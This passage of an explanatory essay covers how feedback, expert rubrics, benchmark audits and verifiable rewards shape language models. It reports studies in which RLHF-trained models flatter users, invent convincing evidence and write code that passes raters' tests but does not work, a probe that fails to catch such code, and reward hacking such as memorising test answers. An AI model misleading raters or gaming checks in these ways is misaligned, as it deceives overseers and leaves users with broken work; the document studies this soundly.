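| Model | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preferences | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
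| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models gave way most often before any of these later stages, and training on preferences made two of them less likely to do so. This is decent evidence that feedback need not make a model less accurate, and that some of the tendency to give way comes from text. It does not rule out harm from human ratings, because the models are small and their developers used methods that adjust a model directly towards the preferred answers, without a separate reward model. The demonstrations may also include answers from older models that were trained on human ratings.

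In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to compare how strongly the preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user. In Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' choices, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in a five-country dataset designed to capture diverse values.

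Much of the agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in the Arena votes and −2.3 points in the five-country data. Who the raters are and what they are told to do evidently make a large difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if users in a dataset are mostly right, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and the model can still learn that agreement itself earns reward.

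A weak preference in the data can also have a strong effect on the model. If we ignore ties, Anthropic's crowd workers favoured the more agreeable answer by odds of 35.5 to 24.9, or 1.43 to 1. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, the reward gap would be ln 1.43, or about 0.35, and full optimisation with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds on the agreeable answer by about 35. Real answers differ in many ways, and the results for SmolLM3 and Tülu suggest that a preference for truth sometimes outweighs one for agreement.

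### Approval without correctness

A model can also get a wrong answer approved without flattering anyone, by making the mistake harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to evaluate it and could run their own tests.

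For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's ratings of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. In a pilot study, raters had typically written two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
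|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the originals, so they had not become lazier. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests.

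Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. The fault was therefore in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. The percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems, because the models had only seven billion parameters and the raters had only minutes. The programming result also relies on a researcher-designed stand-in for human judgement. Still, Silver and Sutton's ceiling describes only part of the problem. A ceiling would stop a model from improving, but the models trained for approval became better at convincing raters, which made the raters' judgements less accurate.

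### Confidence

Ratings can also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration, at least with respect to the corpus, but the RLHF objective does not.

Suppose that 70% of bridges of a certain type are safe, that the earlier model gives "safe" a probability of 0.7, and that raters choose "safe" in 70% of comparisons. Nobody has made a mistake. But the reward gap is ln(7/3), and with β at 0.25 the odds on "safe" become

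(7/3) × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 69 to 1.

The model now answers "safe" more than 98% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about bridges. Measurements of GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues discussed in 2025 fit this pattern. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. They matched less well afterwards.

A model could still write "I am about 70% sure" in its answer, and developers could reward it for doing so. But a rater who reads a single answer can't tell whether 70% is the right figure. Somebody would have to collect many such answers and check how many were right.

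### Work that nobody can judge

Patel asked Hassabis how anyone could label a model's work as acceptable or not once people couldn't assess it, giving the example of a proposed change to a million lines of code. Hassabis replied that a system without proper grounding would fail to achieve its goals in the world. That answer covers mistakes that show up as failures, but not a change that works as intended and also does something its users would have refused if they had understood it.

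When Patel pressed the point, Hassabis suggested using narrow AI tools to analyse and summarise what a more general system was doing. He said developers could also let the system act inside a secure simulation, or study its internal representations. The system might also explain its own reasoning, as Kasparov could explain a move, provided developers were confident that the explanation matched its actual reasoning.

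That proviso matters because the models in Wen and colleagues' reading task gave explanations, and training had made the wrong ones more convincing. The same experiments give some reason for caution about studying internal representations. A probe that worked very well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did little better than chance at detecting the RLHF model's wrong programs.

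Several research groups have worked on using models to help raters, an approach known as scalable oversight. One model might split a task into parts small enough to check, write test cases, or criticise another model's answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. These methods all try to replace a judgement that is too hard for the rater with an easier one. For example, if a model flags a contradiction between a load table and a drawing in a thousand-page design, an engineer who couldn't assess the whole design can still check those two pages.

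There is some evidence that this works. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models read stories and debate the answers to questions about them, then had people who couldn't read the stories answer the questions. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. But Wen and colleagues note that such methods have rarely been tested on subtle errors like those RLHF produced in their experiments.

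Khan's judges also had an advantage that a bridge engineer may lack, because both debaters had read a story that contained the answer to every question. If two models have both learned the same wrong wind speed from reports that copied it from the handbook, neither will dispute it. An engineer who checks the figure in her own copy of the handbook will find that it agrees, so somebody would have to measure the wind to discover the error.

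## What experts add, and how reliable their answers are

An engineer who has worked on the estuary for years may doubt the handbook's wind figure without measuring the wind herself. She might know that it comes from a weather station twenty kilometres inland, or remember gusts that tore the sheeting off her scaffolding. A rater who has only read the reports has no such reason for doubt. Developers now pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists large sums for this kind of knowledge.

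### What an expert can supply

An expert can show a model how to do work that few people can do. A published bridge design usually contains the final calculation but leaves out the designs the engineer rejected and her reasons, which she can write down in a demonstration. She can also catch errors that look right to non-specialists like the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

Some of what experts know is missing from any corpus because they can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An experienced inspector, for example, may tap a bolt and hear that it is loose, yet be unable to describe the sound. She can still pass on some of this knowledge by picking the better of two reports, even if she can't explain her choice. If a developer asks her to list her criteria instead, she will leave out whatever she can't state, but the developer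 will learn much more about the reasons she can state than her choice between reports would reveal.

Experts' judgements can also carry information about past outcomes. By Silver and Sutton's definition, a surgeon who reads a treatment plan and approves it before anyone has tested it is prejudging. But if she has followed a thousand earlier patients, her verdict is partly based on what happened to them.

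In training, this knowledge takes several forms. An expert may write a worked solution for the model to imitate, or a rubric that lists criteria for marking answers to a particular request. She may also build a task with an automatic check, such as a spreadsheet with a planted error and a program that tests whether the model has fixed it. A worked solution gives the model one answer to copy, while a rubric or check can score any number of attempts at the same task.

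### From a doctor's criteria to a reward

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for these conversations, nearly ten for each, and a language model checks whether each answer meets them.

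Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this type for training as well as testing. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ. A judge model sets cⱼ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

One of their example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours to correct severely acidic blood. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. The table shows how a shortened version of the rubric applies to two invented answers. Answer A includes the calculation and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

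| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the partial correction | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the arithmetic | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the acidity | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores almost as well as the safe one because the criteria, though each is sensible on its own, are added up. Gunjal and colleagues set these weights by hand and acknowledge that fixed sums can be brittle. They got better results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge's score then determines how much a dangerous dose matters.

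With that method, a seven-billion-parameter model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's scores without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, both provided the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond result is less open to this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

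Doctors contributed to these results indirectly, since language models wrote the main training rubrics from reference answers that stood in for experts. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench conversations, Gunjal and colleagues found that training on human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Model-written rubrics did about as well, at 35.9%, when the model had reference answers to work from, but gave 32.0% without them. Fine-tuning on the expert answers gave only 20.4%. An expert may therefore be able to write one good answer and leave a model to turn it into criteria, but training a model to copy that answer seems a poor way to use it, at least for the small model tested here.

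Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical solution even when its final answer is right.

### How often experts agree

Someone still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and doctors often disagree about this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians had independently judged whether a given answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

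That may sound like good agreement, but the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by luck. Two people who each say "met" at random 77% of the time agree in 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% of cases. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is roughly (0.775 − 0.65) / 0.35 ≈ 0.36, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Other medical judgements have similar problems. In trials of psychiatric diagnosis that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, κ for major depression was 0.28. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline abnormalities.

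Removing unusually strict or lenient doctors would barely reduce the disagreement, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. About 82% was specific to the case, including any inconsistency in a single doctor's judgement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer, more complete cases should therefore help a little, though these two kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

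HealthBench found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is a reason to use the model for grading, since it is much cheaper. But agreement doesn't show that the model or the physicians are right, because nobody tracked what happened to patients who took the advice.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped build the tasks, each of which required a piece of work such as a legal memo, a sales forecast or a factory layout. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work from AI models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

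The researchers scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. They defined the agreement between two experts as the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

where H₁ and H₂ are the experts' scores. It was 71%, and agreement between experts and an automated grader was 66%. On this measure, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so both figures are less impressive than they look. The automated grader also agreed less well with experts about work from OpenAI's more capable models. It was itself an OpenAI model, and models tend to favour their own answers.

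Some of the disagreement was probably about taste. The experts considered layout and style as well as accuracy, so two of them could accept the same facts and still choose different reports. They also made their choices without seeing the work tested in practice. An industrial engineer could prefer a factory layout that would have slowed production, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, where an experienced professional might have the most to add.

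### Errors in answers that experts had checked

Experts miss errors even in mathematics and programming, which seem safer because an expert can supply a definite answer or a test that a program can run. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, and OpenAI found many errors in tests that experts had already reviewed.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a collection of very hard problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Other mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a human review to follow. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed the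 other 12.

In the other two collections, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a model has to change a piece of software, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three software engineers independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of the problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a further audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

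| Collection | What the audit examined | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The whole collection | AI models, then people | Errors in 42% of problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, those o3 often failed | At least six engineers per problem | Flaws in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, those an automatic filter flagged | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 200 broken tasks by the first method, 249 by the second |

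The percentages are not comparable because the 59.4% covers only the audited problems in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. The audited problems were ones that a strong model kept failing, and such problems are more likely than others to have faulty tests. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and any flaws in the other 362 would add to that.

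The audits found different kinds of errors, which would have different effects if a developer used the tasks for training. Many of the software tests reject correct work. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another problem described one fault, but its tests covered three. Used as a training reward, such tests would penalise good solutions and favour those that happened to meet the unstated requirements.

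A wrong answer in FrontierMath would probably do less harm in training. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. A correct solution would get no reward, but neither would nearly all wrong ones, so the problem would mostly waste computing time. If the mathematician made a natural mistake, though, the model might make it too, and training would then reinforce it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the errors were corrected, but the models' rankings stayed similar.

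Tests that accept incomplete work are more worrying as rewards, and they are harder to find because a search that starts from failures will miss them. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share the AI agents found. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed that training on such tests is likely to produce code that passes them but still doesn't work.

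A model may also pass a faulty test because its training data contained the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it got the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

One likely reason the earlier reviews missed so much is that reviewing a solution is different from solving the problem. A mathematician who follows a colleague's argument line by line can accept a wrong step. An engineer who checks a test against the original fix sees it pass, but she can't tell from that whether the test would fail another, equally good fix. Hundreds of attempts by models made that easy to find out.

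### When experience produces skill

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle a long disagreement about whether to trust experts' intuitions. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses, whose quick judgements were often excellent. Kahneman came from a tradition that had found many experts no better than simple formulas. They concluded that experience produces skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has been able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

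An anaesthetist usually meets both conditions, because a wrong dose changes the patient's pulse and breathing within minutes. A radiologist who passes a scan as clear may never hear whether the patient had a tumour. A stock picker gets plenty of prompt feedback, but the market is too irregular for that feedback to teach much.

The same engineer can be skilled at one question and not at another. If she guesses which welds are faulty and an ultrasound test follows the same afternoon, she will improve. Her opinion about which design will last a century has little feedback behind it. Even moderately rare failures are hard to learn from. Take the familiar and the new cable repair from the earlier example, with failure rates of 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, and suppose each engineer has seen ten of each. The chance that she has seen no failures at all is

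0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 54%.

More than half of such engineers would have no evidence from their own work that the methods differ. If twenty engineers pooled their records, they could expect to find about ten failures of the familiar repair and two of the new one. Asking the same twenty for their opinions would lose most of this evidence, because an engineer who has seen no failures can report only a preference.

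Experts' skills are also narrower than their job titles. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on doctors' reasoning in which performance on one case did not predict performance on the next. A developer who hires a cardiologist may therefore know little about how well she will judge a particular answer.

The audits found so many errors in the work of mathematicians and programmers even though both work in very regular environments and often get prompt feedback. But when they write a new problem, they have had no feedback on it yet. The author knows from experience which steps usually go wrong, but the problem is untested until other people or models try to solve it.

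### Whether experts are a bottleneck

The revenue of Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, gives some idea of how much developers spend on expert knowledge. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In February, *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (Minfin, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them a total of more than $1.5 million a day. That averages about $50 a day each, and an expert can earn up to $100 an hour, so most of them must work only occasionally.

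Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who co-founded Oak Lab with him, thinks this dependence will hold AI back. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that there are endlessly many things to learn and that a system that learned from its own experience could learn any of them. A system that learns from human-designed data, he says, needs someone who can tell good data from bad in each new subject. He asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday.

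His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. To train it on artificial data, a developer would have to hire specialists to work out what the echoes should be like, and "the domain expert has to exist first". A drone that learned from its own flights would not need one. Some knowledge can't come from an expert because it concerns the learner's own body. Javed says that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to pronounce "Paris", he would make a different sound.

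The podcast's hosts objected that a developer can see from the training loss which data help, and that several self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulators. Javed replied that large teams of engineers built those simulators, noticed where they differed from real roads and fixed the differences. He wants the agent to do this itself, by learning a model of the world and correcting it when its predictions fail. He complains that current models stop learning once people start to use them, but he doesn't object to pretraining or to learning from human culture.

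One reply is that experts' work produces many more judgments when they write grading criteria than when they judge answers themselves. At an hour per comparison, experts would need about 500 working years to make a million comparisons like those in GDPval. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics contain roughly 155,000 criteria, and the model wrote 16 answers to each question in training. A judge that applied every criterion separately would make about 2.5 million decisions in one pass through the questions, without any doctor taking part.

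But reusing a test also repeats its mistakes. A rater who misjudges one answer affects one comparison, whereas a test that requires the wrong function name fails every correct solution that uses a different one. The audits give reason not to assume that such errors are rare. The AI-assisted reviews suggest that models can do much of the work of finding them, although people still made the final decisions.

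The reply also partly works for the drone. An engineer who doesn't know how to fly by echo can still fit a collision sensor and reward the drone for reaching the far end of a warehouse without hitting anything. This weakens Javed's claim that a specialist in echolocation has to exist first. But it supports his main point, because the drone would learn from what happens when it flies, and the engineer would only choose the goal.

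Choosing the goal still takes some care. If she rewarded the drone only for staying in the air without colliding, it could learn to hover in the middle of the warehouse, and somebody would have to notice and change the reward.

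## Learning from outcomes in games, proofs, code and experiments

The drone in the warehouse would learn from its own collisions, without a person judging each flight. This is grounding as correction, which developers already use on a large scale where a computer can easily check results, such as who won a game, whether a proof is valid, or whether a program passes its tests.

### One step of training

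Suppose a developer wants a language model to write a program that calculates the tension in each of the bridge's cables, and has tests that compare the program's results with known cases. The model writes eight different programs. A checker runs the tests and gives each program a reward r of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. A common training method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

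Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program then has an A of about 1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase

Σ Aᵢ log π(yᵢ | x),

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives program yᵢ in response to request x. This makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. Developers usually limit how far one step can move the probabilities, and then the model goes on to another problem.

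If all eight programs fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds with probability p gets at least one success in eight attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 8% if p is 1%, but about 1 in 125,000 if p is one in a million. The method therefore depends on the model already solving a problem occasionally.

### Go with and without human games

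AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating people. Its developers trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself. In its second game against Lee, it played a move it estimated a person would choose about once in 10,000 times, so learning from human games had not limited it to the moves people usually play.

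Its successor AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with only the rules and random play. Its network took a position and produced a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program searched ahead through possible continuations, which gave it a better set of move probabilities, q. After the game, training lowered

(z − v)² − Σ q log p,

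where z is the actual result. If the network had predicted 0.8 and the program lost, the first term was (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, and training lowered its prediction for positions like that one.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero, a more general version, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play.

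AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo, so the score doesn't show how much training on human games limited AlphaGo. For a fairer comparison, the developers trained a network of the new design on professionals' games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within a day. This is good evidence for Sutton's distinction between predicting what a person would do and predicting what will happen.

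Learning from outcomes is unusually easy in Go. The program has the exact rules and can play millions of games in a few days. Every game also has a winner, even if both players move at random, so an untrained program gets useful feedback from the start.

### A hundred million proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker.

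AlphaProof also needed problems to work on, and few existed in Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a language model based on Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, ranging from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions. AlphaProof eventually trained on about 80 million formal problems. For an especially hard problem, it could generate variants and train only on those.

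In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a separate geometry program it reached the silver-medal standard. Systems that use Lean have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two such systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. AxiomProver and a third system, Aristotle, have also produced formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

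*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says the checker eliminates hallucinations completely. This is true of the steps in a proof, but if translating a problem into Lean changed its meaning, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Such errors do little harm in training, because the proof is still correct, but they matter more to a mathematician who wants to know whether the original statement is true.

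The checker also can't detect a false assumption about nature. An engineer could prove in Lean that a bridge will stand if the wind never exceeds a certain speed, and the proof would still be valid if the wind did exceed it. Every theorem AlphaProof proves already follows from the axioms, so even a hundred million proofs contain no information about how strong the wind gets. This is why Sutton regards mathematics as a special case.

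### What pretraining contributes

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained language model that it had trained further on problems with checkable answers, without any demonstrations of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had set out its work in the required format. During this training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write longer solutions and go back over earlier steps. However, its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began by fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples.

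The rewards made a large difference, but the starting model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and could solve about one problem in six. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that this starting point is essential. He says reinforcement learning has produced models that win Olympiad gold medals and write entire applications, but nobody could have trained such models from scratch, because an untrained model would never have earned a reward.

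A rough calculation supports him. If a network with random weights chooses each token from 50,000 options, its chance of writing one particular 50-token program is about 1 in 10²³⁵. Even if a trillion trillion programs would pass the tests, the chance of writing any of them would be only 1 in 10²¹¹. Because random play in Go always produces a winner while random text essentially never passes a test, AlphaZero's success without human data is weak evidence about whether a system could learn to program without it.

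Sutton agrees that human knowledge need not do any harm in principle, but he objects to starting with it because of the history of AI. He told Patel in their interview that researchers who did so became attached to that knowledge and eventually lost to others whose methods relied on experience and computation. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychology.

Patel thinks a method that requires no human knowledge will probably win in the end. But he points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman even though it started from human games, and he doesn't see why the first generally intelligent system couldn't start the same way. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

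Sutton's own examples also fit Patel's position fairly well. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Sutton cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience works (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). Both systems began with human data and went well beyond it through experience, but only AlphaZero and similar programs show that a system can do without human data.

Javed has a more technical objection to starting from today's models. He and Sutton want a network to learn how fast each of its weights should change, so that new lessons do not overwrite old knowledge. Javed told Sequoia Capital that a network has to learn these rates along with the knowledge, so developers would have to train a new model rather than add the method to an existing one. This objection does not rule out training the new model on text.

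### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, verifiable rewards might only make it solve those problems more consistently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

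An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. The table gives a model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt and its average pass@k over both.

| | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

The trained model does much better with only one attempt, but with 128 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems.

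Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before the training than after it, with 128 attempts at each problem. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

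The original models might have reached some right answers by luck, so the researchers read their reasoning on the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school-level problems that the original model rarely solved, at least one solution reached the correct answer through correct reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

By contrast, models did learn to solve new problems when trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. Those solutions add reasoning from outside the model being trained, while a verifiable reward only selects among that model's own attempts.

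Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA disputed the general conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than in earlier experiments, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles, mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt, and the gains tended to be largest on tasks where the original was weakest. The shorter training and narrower range of problems in earlier experiments may therefore explain part of what Yue and colleagues found.

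*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a model could gain an ability without learning anything new about the steps involved. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training on single steps raises each 30% to 70%, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

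To test this, they invented four algebraic systems, trained models only on single operations, and then gave them problems with two to five operations. The models' accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of their accuracies on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But training for the highest average reward made the models worse at some problems.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the original model gets. At 0.24% per attempt, it has about a 27% chance of solving the five-step problem in 128 attempts, and a 99% chance in 2,000. So the two groups disagree partly about how many attempts to allow. The difference between 0.24% and 17% would matter to an engineer who needs one correct calculation, especially if she can't tell which of 2,000 answers is correct.

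Studies of what happens inside the models also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training but had one by the end, and concludes that training created them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a model might develop new features for reasoning and still represent errors the same way.

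*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model most needs new methods for the problems it never solves, but these give it no successful attempts to learn from. The paper argues that a curriculum can help the model past this obstacle. AlphaProof uses a similar idea when it practises on variants of a hard problem.

### One bit for twenty thousand tokens

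Even when a model does get a reward, it learns little from each attempt. A result of pass or fail contains at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where p is the chance of passing. This is one bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Patel points out that an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long. If it is 20,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.00005 bits per token. In pretraining it gets a correction at every token, so even at one bit each, the same length of text would provide 20,000 bits.

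The reward also doesn't show which part of the attempt was responsible for the result. If a program passes despite containing unnecessary steps, the basic method makes those steps more likely along with everything else. A program with a single mistake in its last line gets the same reward as one that was wrong from the beginning.

Patel contrasts learning only from a reward at the end with the way animals learn from everything they observe. An engineer who watches the bridge deck sway during a test learns about its stiffness whether or not the test succeeds. Patel has heard from researchers that simply fine-tuning a language model on everything it observes doesn't work well. He suggests that a model could decide when to fine-tune itself and be rewarded if this helps with later tasks. A world model has an advantage here because every observation can correct its predictions, even when the agent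 earns no reward.

### When a good score is not a good result

An automatic check can also reward the wrong thing. If the tests for the cable program use only ten bridges, a model can pass by storing and returning those ten answers, but it would then fail on every other bridge. The training step described above would make storing the answers more likely, because the reward depends only on the tests.

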